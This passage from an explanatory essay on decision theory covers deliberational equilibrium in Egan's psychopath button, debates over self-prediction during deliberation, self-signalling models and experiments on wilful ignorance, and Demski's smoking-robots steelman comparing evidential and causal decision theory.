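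Vassend treats ratifiability as a relative of the tickle defence, because in both the agent conditions on something that comes before the act. For an agent that can't observe its procedure, a decision is more useful to condition on than an urge, because the agent needs to know only what it has decided, not why. If a lesion, a desire or a decision rule affects the act only through the decision, an agent that knows its decision learns nothing more about that cause from the act.

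Ratifiability does not help Paul choose, however. Once he has decided to press, pressing is worth −89, and leaving the button alone is better. Suppose that 3% of people who decide against pressing are psychopaths. If Paul decides against pressing, pressing is then worth 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = +6.7, and he should want to press, so neither option is ratifiable.

Brian Skyrms offered a way to describe what happens to such an agent by treating deliberation as a process. The agent starts with a probability for each act and calculates their values. It then shifts probability towards the acts that are better than its current mixture. Because its new inclination is evidence about its type, it updates its beliefs, recalculates the values and shifts again. It stops at a deliberational equilibrium, where it has no reason to shift any further. One rule for the shifts, based on work by the mathematician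 John Nash, is

new P(A) = [k · P(A) + G(A)] / [k + Σ G(B)]

Here G(A) is the amount by which the value of A exceeds the average value of the agent's current mixture, or zero if it does not. The sum covers all available acts, and a larger k makes the agent more cautious.

For Paul, pressing and not pressing are equally good when 10 × (1 − p) = 100 × p, where p is his probability of being a psychopath. This happens at p = 1/11, or about 0.091. With k = 100 and the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.03 from above, he approaches this point quickly:

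| Stage | Probability of pressing | Probability of being a psychopath | Value of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.023 | 0.050 | +4.50 |
| After one shift | 0.064 | 0.086 | +0.56 |
| After two shifts | 0.069 | 0.090 | +0.09 |
| Equilibrium | 0.070 | 0.091 | 0 |

At the start, the average value of his mixture is 0.023 × 4.5, or about 0.10, so G is 4.40 for pressing and zero for not pressing. His new probability of pressing is (100 × 0.023 + 4.40)/104.40, or about 0.064. If Paul were less cautious, with k = 10, his probability would jump to 0.32 and then have to fall.

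On this view, CDT recommends that Paul remain undecided, not that he press. Schwarz describes two accounts of this undecided state. It may be a distinctive psychological state in which some chancy process below conscious reasoning picks the act, or it may consist only in the agent's uncertainty about what it will do. Arif Ahmed objects that someone who is indifferent between two acts can be fairly confident of doing one of them only if they have given up their agency. Schwarz replies that a person can be indifferent between two equally good options, settle on one, and be confident of taking it. He grants that agents in unstable problems may have reduced agency, with full control over their indecision but only probabilistic control over what they do.

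This answer is better than telling Paul to press, but it doesn't fully match Egan's intuition. Paul still has a 7% chance of pressing, and if he does, he will conclude that he has probably just killed himself.

A problem can also have more than one equilibrium. In an example from *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, an agent chooses a red, green or transparent box after a demon has predicted its choice:

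| | Demon predicted red | Demon predicted green | Demon predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

An agent is in equilibrium if it is certain that it will take the transparent box, since every box is then worth £100. It is also in equilibrium if it is inclined two-thirds towards red and one-third towards green, which makes red and green worth £110 each. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent may stop at any equilibrium or only at one it could reach by suitable deliberation. Schwarz thinks the agent should be at the best equilibrium, which here is the mixture of red and green.

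### When the type is the procedure

In *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed (2010) argues that if Newcomb's problem and similar cases do not refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. He also rejects the claim that CDT can avoid recommending that Paul press the button. His argument, which Schwarz discusses, adds a second button, B. Pressing B has the same effect as pressing Egan's button, A, but it costs a small fee and is not evidence of being a psychopath. Pressing B is clearly better than doing nothing, and CDT prefers A to B because A has the same effect without the fee. Ahmed infers that CDT must prefer pressing A to doing nothing.

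Schwarz replies that the value of pressing A depends on what the other options are. He assigns +10 to surviving without psychopaths and −90 to dying. A CDT agent that has to choose between A and B should expect to press A, and so become confident that it is a psychopath. Pressing A is then worth about −90, although pressing B would be worse. If the alternative to A is doing nothing, the agent should be 90% inclined to do nothing, and pressing A is worth 0. Ahmed's comparison would work only if the agent's beliefs about itself stayed the same when its options changed.

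In the choice between A and B, all psychopaths die whichever button the agent presses, so it is puzzling that only pressing A is a sign of psychopathy. Schwarz concludes that the case makes sense only if psychopathy is strongly correlated with following CDT. An EDT agent would pay the fee and press B to get the better news, while a CDT agent would press A. When an agent that doesn't know its decision procedure finds itself leaning towards A, it learns that it probably runs CDT, and so concludes that it is probably a psychopath.

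### Predicting a choice while making it

Skyrms's process requires Paul to have a probability of pressing while he is still deciding whether to press. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn think that such probabilities have no place in deliberation. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) distinguishes predicting an act from deciding on it, using the example of a volunteer whose thoughts neuroscientists can control through a chip in his brain. They tell him they plan to send him for a walk at lunchtime. He believes them and predicts that he will walk, but his prediction rests on evidence, whereas a decision would rest on his reasons for walking.

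Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two versions of the claim. The weak thesis is that an agent does not give probability zero or one to any of the options it is choosing among. The strong thesis is that it gives them no probabilities at all. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, amends the weak thesis to require only that the agent regard each option as a serious possibility, since something can have probability zero and still be possible. He accepts the strong thesis but allows the agent to be certain that it will choose one or another of its options.

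Spohn treats a probability as a betting rate, the price of a fair bet divided by what it pays. Suppose, as a made-up example, that act A is worth 5 to an agent and act B is worth 8. A bookmaker offers a bet that costs 6 and pays 10 if the agent does A. The agent should accept it and do A, for a total of 5 + 4 = 9. If the bet instead costs 3 and pays 5, doing A would bring only 5 + 2 = 7, so the agent should refuse the bet and do B. The rate is 0.6 in both cases, but the agent accepts one bet and refuses the other. Because its willingness to bet depends on the gain, it has no betting rate for A and therefore, on this view, no probability for A.

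Rabinowicz notes that this argument seems to assume the agent is certain it will maximize expected utility. An agent that doesn't know its own decision procedure may be unable to assume this. Suppose a bookmaker offers such an agent a bet that it will take one box in Newcomb's problem. The agent can't tell from the size of the prize alone whether it will win, so the odds matter to it after all.

Levi argues that an agent with betting rates for its own options has no real choice. Suppose it prefers a to b, and someone offers a bet that pays S if it does a. The agent can guarantee a win by doing a, so it should be willing to pay any price up to S. Its betting rate for a is therefore 1. If its probability for a is also 1, and this means complete certainty, b is no longer a serious possibility. The agent can then only choose the option it prefers, so a theory of rational choice has nothing to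 rule out. Levi claims that an agent can't use probabilities for its own options to calculate expected values while it deliberates, and that they are therefore useless, but he does not claim that they are incoherent.

Rabinowicz objects that an agent may be willing to take the bet and do a, yet unwilling to take the bet alone, because it doubts that it will do a. Levi answers that an agent with such doubts does not regard doing both as under its control. It is predicting its own behavior as an outside observer would, and Levi does not object to that kind of prediction.

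Other critics reject the link between probabilities and bets. James Joyce argues that Levi relies on a flawed way of measuring belief, and that CDT does not force agents to predict their own acts. He still thinks beliefs about one's own acts are essential to agency, though they do not help justify those acts. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, responds to arguments based on agency, betting and the supposed emptiness of choice, and suggests many theoretical uses for probabilities for one's own acts. According to Katia Vavova, he thinks the thesis conflicts with mainstream commitments in epistemology and decision theory. Some of the dispute may be about words. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that Joyce's own account amounts to the thesis he rejects, once we allow for how he uses terms such as "intention", "prediction" and "belief".

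The strong thesis would seriously restrict an agent that wants to infer its type. If the agent has a probability for each type and for each act given each type, these determine its probability of each act. In the lesion example, 82% of people with the lesion smoke and 18% of those without it do. Since 20% of people have the lesion, the probability of smoking is 0.2 × 0.82 + 0.8 × 0.18, or about 0.31. An agent with only these figures can't refuse to assign a probability to its own smoking without giving up some of them. EDT alone does not require the agent to have a probability for smoking. As Rabinowicz explains, EDT needs the probabilities of outcomes given acts, which an agent could have while leaving the probabilities of the acts undefined.

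Rabinowicz also considers a milder version of the thesis, which suits agents whose world-model is separate from their decision module. In this version, the part of the mind that holds beliefs can predict the choice, but the part that chooses can't use the prediction. Formal models of self-predicting agents also include the agent's probabilities for its own actions. But the two parts can't be completely separate in Paul's case. To calculate the value of pressing, a CDT module has to look up the probability that he is a psychopath, which depends on the probability his world-model assigns to his pressing.

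## Choosing in order to look good to oneself

In the smoking lesion and the psychopath button, an agent cares about its type because of what comes with it, such as cancer or death. People also want to be honest, brave or generous for its own sake, and they often can't tell by introspection whether they are. Their actions are evidence about this, so they have a reason to act in ways that make them look good to themselves. Economists and psychologists call this self-signalling.

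### Outcome utility and diagnostic utility

Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec introduced the standard model of self-signalling in 1995 and developed it in a 2003 chapter. As Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, explain, it concerns a trait that matters to a person, that the person can't observe by introspection, and that actions may reveal. An act x then has the total utility

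V(x) = u(x, θ₀) + λ · Σ P(θ | x) · v(θ)

The first term is outcome utility, the satisfaction the person gets from what the act brings about, given their actual type θ₀. The second is diagnostic utility, the satisfaction they get from what the act reveals. P(θ | x) is the probability that they are type θ given the act x, v(θ) is how pleasant it would be to discover that they were that type, and λ is the weight of self-image.

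*A Response to Prelec* discusses a case in which outcome utility and diagnostic utility conflict. Someone who has quit smoking is considering a single cigarette. Smoking it has positive outcome utility, because one cigarette is enjoyable and does little harm, but negative diagnostic utility, because it would suggest that the person hasn't really quit.

Bodner and Prelec divide the person into a part that selects acts and a part that interprets them. The first part's choices depend on the person's actual type, which the second part can infer only from the act. This resembles the division between a decision module and a world-model, except that the world-model's conclusions produce feelings, which the decision module takes into account.

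In a constructed example, half of all people are good and half are bad, and nobody knows which they are. A virtuous act has a disutility of 3 for a good person and 7 for a bad person, and diagnostic utility is 5 times the probability of being good. Suppose that only good people act. People can then infer with certainty from their own choice whether they are good. Acting is worth 5 − 3 = 2 to a good person and 5 − 7 = −2 to a bad one, while not acting is worth 0 to both, so only good people act, as supposed.

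Economists call a self-consistent pattern like this an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, nobody acts. Not acting then reveals nothing, so everyone keeps a 0.5 probability of being good and a diagnostic utility of 2.5. A good person who acted would get at most 5 − 3 = 2, so even good people don't act.

Everyone is better off when nobody acts. If people interpret their acts correctly, their probabilities of being good average 0.5 across the population, so diagnostic utility averages 2.5 whatever they do. The 3 units of utility that each good person gives up to act are therefore a net loss, unless the act also benefits someone else.

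### Believing one's own signal

Now suppose that people care more about their self-image, and diagnostic utility is 10 times the probability of being good. If acting proved that a person was good, it would be worth 10 − 7 = 3 even to a bad person, so bad people would want to act too. The result depends on how people interpret their acts. Bodner and Prelec consider agents that take their acts at face value, ignoring their desire for good news, and agents that discount them because they know they had this motive.

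If agents discount their acts, bad people can't all act, because acting would then leave the probability of being good at 0.5, and a bad person would get 5 − 7 = −2 from acting and 0 from abstaining. They can't all abstain either, because acting would then be convincing evidence of being good, and a bad person would get 10 − 7 = 3 from it. In equilibrium, a bad person must therefore be indifferent between acting and abstaining. If q is the probability that someone who acts is good, this requires 10q − 7 = 0, so q = 0.7. By Bayes' rule, q = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5r), where r is the probability that a bad person acts, so r = 3/7. Good people always act, since they get 7 − 3 = 4 from it.

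Face-value agents still interpret the act as they could when the weight was 5. They take acting as proof that they are good and not acting as proof that they are bad. The example has to stipulate this interpretation, since neither type would act if they didn't want good news about themselves. Acting is then worth 7 to good people and 3 to bad people, so everyone acts and becomes certain that they are good, although half of them are bad.

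| Weight of self-image | Interpretation | Good people who act | Bad people who act | Probability of being good after acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Either | All | None | 1 |
| 10 | Discounted | All | 3/7 | 0.7 |
| 10 | Face value | All | All | 1 |

Discounting doesn't always stop people from sending signals that convince nobody. If a bad person lost 4 instead of 7 by acting, all discounting agents would act at the higher weight. A bad person would get 10 × 0.5 − 4 = 1 by acting, but 0 by revealing that they were bad. The act would leave everyone's beliefs unchanged, but anyone who stopped would be worse off.

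Mijović-Prelec and Prelec use this distinction to explain self-deception. They describe a doctoral student who had little to show for about six years of work and announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend said that she never would, she threw her sherry in his face. Her own announcements may have convinced her, because she treated them as evidence. Or she may have known that her prospects were poor and felt compelled to say otherwise.

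They separate three levels of belief to describe the two cases. Deep belief drives what a person does and says, stated belief is what the person says, and experienced belief determines how the person feels afterwards. A person attempts self-deception when their stated belief differs from their deep belief, and succeeds if their experienced belief matches what they said. The student succeeded if she took her announcement at face value. If she discounted it, she attempted self-deception but got little comfort from it.

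### Signals to a later self

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole explain similar behavior through forgetting. In their models of personal rules (2004) and identity (2011), a person may know why they are doing something when they do it, but later remember the act better than the motive. Their later self then has to infer what kind of person they are from what they did. In *Identity as Self-Image*, a review of this literature, Bénabou and Henkel (2025) note that a later self with perfect access to its earlier beliefs and motives would learn nothing more from the act. This is the tickle defence applied over time, because a remembered motive would screen off the act from the kind of person one is.

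The ex-smoker's cigarette shows how forgetting can support a personal rule. In a constructed example, she has a strong will but won't remember this tomorrow, when she will start from a 0.6 probability of being strong-willed. Trying to give up smoking for good takes effort, which lowers her utility by 8 units. If she is strong-willed, she will succeed and gain 20 units, but otherwise she will fail. Tomorrow she will therefore try only if her probability of being strong-willed is above 8/20 = 0.4.

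Suppose that 20% of strong-willed people and 80% of weak-willed people would smoke on an evening like this one. If she abstains, her probability tomorrow that she is strong-willed will be 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08), or about 0.86, and she will make the effort. If she smokes, it will be 0.12/(0.12 + 0.32), or about 0.27, and she will give up trying. The cigarette gives her 2 in pleasure but leaves her 20 − 8 = 12 worse off tomorrow. She might have a harmless reason for smoking it, such as a friend's wedding, but this won't help if she forgets it. She can avoid drawing the wrong conclusion by following a rule never to smoke.

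Such rules can become too strict. Bénabou and Henkel mention misers who fear they are really spendthrifts, and people with anorexia who fear they are really gluttons. To them, a small indulgence seems to reveal a serious flaw.

The 2011 model concerns identities that people invest in, such as a career or a religion. People who have followed a religion's rules for years find more comfort in believing in an afterlife that rewards the faithful, so they want to see themselves as having strong faith. Further observance signals strong faith and adds to the investment. Belief and investment can therefore increase together until the person is worse off overall, which Bénabou and Henkel call an identity trap. The model can also explain taboos. If merely considering what it would take to betray a friend is a sign of disloyalty, a person may refuse to think about it.

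### People who fake their own good news

The best-known experiment on self-signalling tested whether people would change a medical sign that has no effect on their health. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, had 38 undergraduates keep a forearm in cold circulating water before and after exercise. Between the two trials, the students heard that people were born with a good or a bad heart, that a bad heart meant a shorter life, and that the effect of exercise on cold tolerance showed which kind a person had. Some heard that a bad heart increased tolerance, and others heard the opposite.

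According to Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, most students changed their tolerance in the direction that indicated a good heart. Exercise alone can't explain this, because the two groups had opposite instructions. But the sample was small, and the students may also have wanted to look healthy to the experimenters.

Some of the students sincerely denied that they had changed their tolerance on purpose, and researchers disagree about how to explain this. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, opposes the common practice of modelling self-deception on one person deceiving another. In a passage that Mijović-Prelec and Prelec quote, he suggests that the desire for a long life led the students both to try to shift their tolerance and to believe that they weren't trying, and that neither has to be intentional. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that this stretches the idea of motivation, because to shift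 tolerance in the right direction, some part of the mind must register both how long the person would naturally have lasted and how long they actually did.

They cite the case of a stroke patient to show that one response can reflect two contradictory beliefs. He seemed unaware of the left side of his visual field, and when asked whether a target was present, he denied seeing any on the left. But he denied these targets as quickly as he detected ones on the right, and much faster than he answered when there was no target. He had apparently noticed the target and stopped searching. The evidence comes from only one patient with brain damage, but it fits a model in which one process guides action and another produces the person's account of it.

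If self-signalling depends on not recognizing one's own interference, it should be harder when the interference is obvious. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, tested this in four experiments with a dot-tracking task. They asked participants to go as fast as they could and told them that going fast was a sign of either above-average or below-average intelligence. Participants deceived themselves when the feedback on their performance was vague, but not when it gave precise values.

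Sloman and colleagues explain that vagueness lets people treat their own actions as either observations or interventions. Someone who observes that they were fast can use P(s | a) for the hidden state and infer something about their intelligence. But if they know that they sped up in order to look intelligent, they should use P(s), because the speed came from that wish and not from their intelligence.

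Mijović-Prelec and Prelec had participants do a categorization task in a contest with money at stake and repeatedly assess their own performance. These assessments couldn't improve their performance but could make them more optimistic about winning. The amount of self-deception varied with the financial incentives, and participants showed both forms, with and without apparent belief in their own statements. Those who deceived themselves moderately were the most confident, as we would expect if people who deceive themselves a lot start to notice and discount what they say.

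Ravi Dhar and Klaus Wertenbroch's shopping study, which Mijović-Prelec and Prelec also describe, varied how much a choice could reveal about the shopper's self-control. Choosing an apple is evidence of self-control if the alternative is a cookie, but not if it is organic pasta, which is also healthy. Consumers were willing to pay relatively more for a healthy item when the alternatives included unhealthy ones, and relatively more for an unhealthy item when all the alternatives were unhealthy too. A simple preference for healthy food would not explain this, since the items were the same in both settings.

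Experiments on people's beliefs about their own intelligence suggest that they fall between taking evidence about themselves at face value and interpreting it correctly. Bénabou and Henkel describe a study by Markus Möbius and colleagues in which participants took an IQ test and then received four signals, each correct with probability 0.75, about whether they had scored above the median. Participants responded to good news roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but responded too little to bad news. They did not show this asymmetry when the signals were about a robot's performance. Other experiments have had mixed results. Alexander Coutts found no asymmetry among participants who knew they would learn the truth at the end, perhaps because they would not have had long enough to enjoy a flattering belief.

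### Choosing not to find out

People who care about their self-image may also avoid situations in which their choice would reveal too much. In 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested this with a game in which one participant chooses between two options for themselves and an anonymous recipient:

| | Chooser receives | Recipient receives if interests conflict | Recipient receives if interests align |
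|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| Option B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

When choosers knew that their interests conflicted with the recipient's, 74% took option B, giving up $1 so that the recipient would get $4 more. Other choosers knew only that the two cases were equally likely, but could click a button to find out which one they were in. Clicking was free, yet 44% didn't do it, and most of those took option A. If 74% of people care enough about the recipient to give up $1, at most 26% should be content not to know.

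Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, explain this with a self-signalling model. It has to answer an obvious objection, which is that people who choose not to know should realize what this suggests about them. A person's utility is

u = a(θW − c) − kI + μ · E[θ | what the person knew and did]

Here θ is how altruistic the person is, W is the benefit to others of a helpful act, and c is its cost to the person. The variable a is 1 if the person helps and 0 otherwise, and I is 1 if they find out W first, at a cost of k. The last term, the value of self-image, is μ times how altruistic the person can believe they are, given what they knew and did.

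A constructed example shows why ignorance can still work as an excuse. A third of people are selfish (θ = 0) and don't care about their image, a third are mildly altruistic (θ = 0.3), and a third are very altruistic (θ = 0.9). Helping costs 9 and brings others a benefit of 16 with probability 0.8, and nothing otherwise. Finding out whether helping would bring the benefit is free, and μ is 5. Half of the selfish people find out from curiosity but never help.

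Suppose that very altruistic people find out and help if it is useful, while mildly altruistic people stay ignorant and don't help. The expected value of θ for each kind of behavior is then:

- 0.9 for people who learn that helping is useful and help
- 0.6 for people who learn that helping is useless and don't help
- 0.2 for people who stay ignorant and don't help
- 0 for people who learn that helping is useful and don't help

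A mildly altruistic person who stays ignorant gets 5 × 0.2 = 1. If they find out that helping is useful, they get 0.3 × 16 − 9 + 5 × 0.9 = 0.3 from helping and 0 from refusing, so they help. If they find out that it is useless, they get 5 × 0.6 = 3. Finding out is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.84, which is less than 1, so they prefer not to know. A very altruistic person also gets 1 from staying ignorant, but gets 8.52 from finding out.

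Staying ignorant is a bad sign about one's altruism, but knowingly refusing to give useful help is a worse one. In this example, mildly altruistic people who stay ignorant can also truthfully tell themselves that they would have helped if they had known. Grossman and van der Weele prove that an equilibrium with this kind of wilful ignorance exists when the act is likely enough to be useful and information is easy to get. Their model doesn't guarantee wilful ignorance, because it also has an equilibrium in which ignorance looks so bad that no altruistic person chooses it when information is easy to get.

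They ran two experiments to distinguish concern for self-image from concern for outcomes alone. The first, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, used the original payoffs. In one condition, 39 choosers could click the button before deciding, and 54% of them stayed ignorant. In another, choosers had to say what they would do in each case before they could find out which case was real, and only 26% stayed ignorant. People who care only about outcomes should show the opposite pattern, because the information is more useful before they decide. But once people have committed to a choice in each case, they have already revealed how selfish they are, so ignorance no longer protects their self-image.

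In the second experiment, in Frankfurt, 12% of choosers paid €0.50 to avoid the information, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 4% to 28%. As the model requires, recipients also rated choosers who took the selfish option knowingly as less social than those who took it in ignorance. These figures are from the 2013 version of the paper. The published version, *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017), also concludes that the experiments support self-signalling.

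Marta Serra-Garcia and Nora Szech later found a greater willingness to pay for ignorance. Their participants could open an envelope that contained either a $10 donation to charity or nothing, and then chose between donating the contents and taking about $2.50 for themselves. Bénabou and Henkel report that slightly less than half left the envelope closed when opening it was free. About 30% left it closed even when keeping it closed cost them $0.10, and about 70% did when opening it cost $0.10.

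### How much of this is self-image?

Many researchers have found that people avoid information about how their choices affect others. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) combines results from 14 published articles that used versions of the original game, in which 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) stayed ignorant. But the rate varied from 16% to 73%, and some researchers found no effect in Norway or in decisions about donations.

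How often people stay ignorant also depends on details that shouldn't matter to people who care only about outcomes. Zachary Grossman found that ignorance fell when participants had to choose actively whether to find out, and almost disappeared when they had to act to avoid the information. This fits the self-image explanation, because ignorance is a worse excuse for someone who deliberately chose it. But it also fits inattention, since inattentive people tend to keep the default.

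Christine Exley and Judd Kessler designed a control condition to measure how much wilful ignorance is due to self-image. They changed the game so that the chooser's payoff went to a third participant. The choice then revealed nothing about the chooser's selfishness, but the game was just as confusing and the button just as easy to overlook. Fewer people avoided the information in this condition, but many still did. According to Bénabou and Henkel, Exley and Kessler concluded that self-image accounts for about 19% to 34% of the avoidance in the original game. Attributing all the avoidance to self-image would therefore greatly overstate its importance.

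People might also avoid information because they want to look good to others. *Inconvenient Truths* (van der Weele, 2014) found more ignorance and selfishness when the fair option was more expensive for the chooser, but this would happen whether choosers wanted to look good to themselves or to others. Grossman and van der Weele's model also allows both interpretations. In their experiments, recipients couldn't find out whether a chooser had clicked, but the experimenters could. Three participants who had knowingly chosen the selfish option falsely reported in a questionnaire that they had been ignorant, which suggests they cared about the experimenters' opinion.

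Two studies that Bénabou and Henkel describe make it unlikely that social image is the whole explanation. Tara Larson and Monica Capra repeated the game under double-blind conditions, in which even the experimenters couldn't connect choices to people, and 53% of participants still avoided the information. Maja Adena and Steffen Huck studied customers who booked opera tickets online and could add a donation for disadvantaged children. Some customers had to tick a box to continue without donating, stating either that they had already donated or that they declined. Customers who could continue without ticking a box donated less. The opera house could see who donated in both cases, so the difference probably came from how customers felt about ticking the box.

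Other researchers hold that people deceive themselves because this helps them deceive others. Someone who believes they are honest will be more convincing than someone who has to pretend. *Protesting too much*, a commentary on this view by supporters of self-signalling, reverses the explanation. They argue that people want to see themselves as moral, and if they convince themselves that they are, they may also deceive others without feeling guilty. People could have both motives in daily life, and we can conclude from a private choice in a laboratory only that an audience of other people isn't always necessary.

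### From traits to decision procedures

The types in these experiments are traits and preferences, such as health, intelligence, self-control and generosity. The results are evidence that people respond to what their acts would reveal about these types. No participant had to work out which decision procedure they followed, so the results don't show that people infer their decision procedure from their choices.

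Self-signalling doesn't show that people follow EDT. An EDT agent might keep its arm in the water because this would be evidence of a healthy heart. A CDT agent wouldn't do it for that reason, since keeping its arm there can't change its heart, but it might do it to feel reassured. That feeling is an effect of the act, so CDT counts it like any other effect. CDT also counts the ex-smoker's loss of confidence tomorrow, since smoking the cigarette causes it.

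We can still apply Bodner and Prelec's model to decision procedures by letting θ stand for the procedure. In a constructed example, an agent that is equally likely to run EDT or CDT faces Newcomb's problem with $10 in the transparent box. The possible prize in the opaque box is large, the predictor is reliable, and the agent makes no errors in applying its procedure. If the agent cares only about money, taking only the opaque box proves that it runs EDT.

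Suppose that the agent would like to be an EDT agent, and that the satisfaction of thinking it is one is worth $15 times the probability it assigns to being one. If it runs CDT, taking one box costs it $10 but improves its self-image. In the equilibrium for discounting agents, the probability of running EDT after taking one box must be 10/15, or 2/3. This requires CDT agents to take one box half the time, so the likelihood ratio is only 2. If the satisfaction were worth more than $20 times the probability, CDT agents would always take one box, and the agent would learn nothing about its procedure from its choice.

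## Deciding on facts about oneself that one does not know

An agent's decision module can use a fact that its world-model lacks. If an agent likes smoking, its decision module gives smoking a high value, even if its world-model leaves open whether it likes smoking. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* uses this gap in a decision problem to test whether EDT or CDT handles it better. The "steelman" in the title means putting the smoking lesion argument for CDT in its strongest form.

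### A flaw in the smoking lesion

Demski thinks the original problem contradicts itself. It stipulates that people with the lesion smoke more often than people without it. But if they are all EDT agents who know the set-up, they all abstain, whether or not they have the lesion. Smoking is then uncorrelated with the lesion, so EDT gives no reason to abstain.

Demski finds a similar criticism of Egan's Murder Lesion in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. That paper defends functional decision theory, a relative of UDT, and argues that the theory gives the right verdict on a correctly specified version of Murder Lesion.

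A better version of the smoking lesion needs a reason for the two groups to behave differently even though they follow the same decision theory and know the same facts. Demski solves this by giving them different utility functions and hiding this difference from their world-models.

### The smoking robots

Suppose a factory has made equal numbers of two types of robots. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10. The others get no benefit from smoking and value it at −1, because they would have to buy something to smoke. All robots value their own destruction at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on it, whether or not it smokes.

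| | If the hunter destroys it | If the hunter spares it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

The robots know all of this, but they can't see the list, and their world-models don't contain their own utility functions. They also can't introspect, which rules out the tickle defence and means a robot can learn its type only from what it does.

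An EDT smoke-lover values its options as follows:

Smoking: 10 − 100 × P(smoke-lover | smokes)

Abstaining: −100 × P(smoke-lover | abstains)

It therefore prefers to smoke only if the probability that it is a smoke-lover is less than 0.1 higher given smoking than given abstaining. As in the source-code version of Newcomb's problem, we have to solve for these probabilities and the robots' choices together. Demski also assumes that every robot explores, smoking with a small probability ε whichever action it calculates to be better.

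Two simple patterns of behavior are inconsistent. If robots smoke only when they explore, both types smoke equally often, and smoking is no evidence of a robot's type. A smoke-lover then values smoking at 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining at −50, so it would choose to smoke. If smoke-lovers always smoke, smoking is almost conclusive evidence that a robot is one. Smoking is then worth about −90 to a smoke-lover and abstaining about 0, so it would choose to abstain.

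In equilibrium, smoke-lovers smoke slightly more often than the exploration rate, with probability kε. A comment under the essay calculates k for any share n of smoke-lovers below 0.9. When ε is very small, almost all robots abstain, so the probability of being a smoke-lover given abstaining is about n. Smoke-lovers are indifferent when the probability given smoking is 0.1 higher:

kn / (kn + 1 − n) = n + 0.1

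Solving for k gives

k = 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²)

For n = 0.5, this is 1 + 1/(4.5 − 2.5) = 1.5. Suppose there are 100,000 robots of each type and ε is 1%. About 1,500 smoke-lovers and 1,000 other robots smoke, so 60% of smokers are smoke-lovers, compared with about 50% of abstainers. A smoke-lover values smoking at 10 − 60 = −50, the same as abstaining. The other robots value smoking at −1 − 60 = −61, so they smoke only when they explore. Demski suggests that a little noise in the robots' calculations could explain how indifferent smoke-lovers smoke at exactly this rate.

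When the share n of smoke-lovers is above 0.9, the probability of being a smoke-lover given smoking can't be 0.1 higher than n, because it would exceed 1. Smoke-lovers then smoke with probability 10 − 9/n, which no longer depends on ε. If 95 out of 100 robots are smoke-lovers, 50 smoke-lovers smoke, and the other 45 abstain, as do the 5 remaining robots. Smoking proves that a robot is a smoke-lover, so a smoke-lover values it at 10 − 100 = −90. Of the 50 abstainers, 45 are smoke-lovers, so abstaining is also worth −90.

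A CDT smoke-lover does better. Smoking can't put a robot on the hunter's list, so the CDT smoke-lover uses the same probability of destruction for both acts. When half of all robots are smoke-lovers, it values smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50, so it smokes. The hunter destroys it anyway, and it ends up with −90, while an EDT smoke-lover that abstains ends up with −100. At an exploration rate of 1%, 98.5% of EDT smoke-lovers abstain and get this worse result. EDT agents can't reply here, as they can in Newcomb's problem, that they end up with more than CDT agents.

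The robots that don't enjoy smoking could make the opposite mistake. If fewer than 49% of smokers were smoke-lovers, smoking would be good news, and these robots would give up 1 unit of utility to get that news. This doesn't happen in equilibrium, because smokers are more likely than abstainers to be smoke-lovers.

### Going updateless

Demski mainly argues against the view that EDT needs no causal reasoning as long as the agent chooses its policy early enough. In the essay, "updateless EDT" means having an EDT agent choose a policy as soon as it exists. This is simpler than UDT because the agent doesn't have to suppose that its algorithm gives a different output.

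Updateless EDT does solve XOR blackmail, another problem that people use against EDT. An agent's house may have termites, which would cost it a fortune. An honest and accurate predictor sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house has termites or the agent will pay when it gets the letter, but not both. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there are no termites, so an EDT agent pays. An updateless EDT agent refuses because, evaluated before any letter arrives, a policy of paying wouldn't make termites less likely and would sometimes cost $1,000.

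The robots can't benefit from choosing a policy early. Doing so works in XOR blackmail because the agent ignores the letter, but the robots have received no news to ignore. A robot has its utility function from the moment it exists, so choosing a policy of smoking would be just as much evidence of being a smoke-lover as choosing to smoke. Some commenters discussed whether the robots could escape the problem by building successors that run CDT, but an updateless EDT robot is no better off than an ordinary one in the choices it makes itself.

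*Smoking Lesion Steelman* offers an explanation for why CDT succeeds here. The tickle defence assumes that the agent can observe every input to its decision, and if it could, EDT and CDT would agree. When the agent can't observe all the inputs, CDT ignores exactly the correlations that would disappear if it could. On this account, CDT is the right way for an agent with limited self-knowledge to imitate one with full self-knowledge.

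### How natural is the robots' ignorance?

Demski admits that the robots are badly designed, since an engineer could simply copy the utility function into the world-model. Demski still considers the design plausible as an extrapolation of the AI systems of the time, and as a model of one aspect of people's ignorance about their own values.

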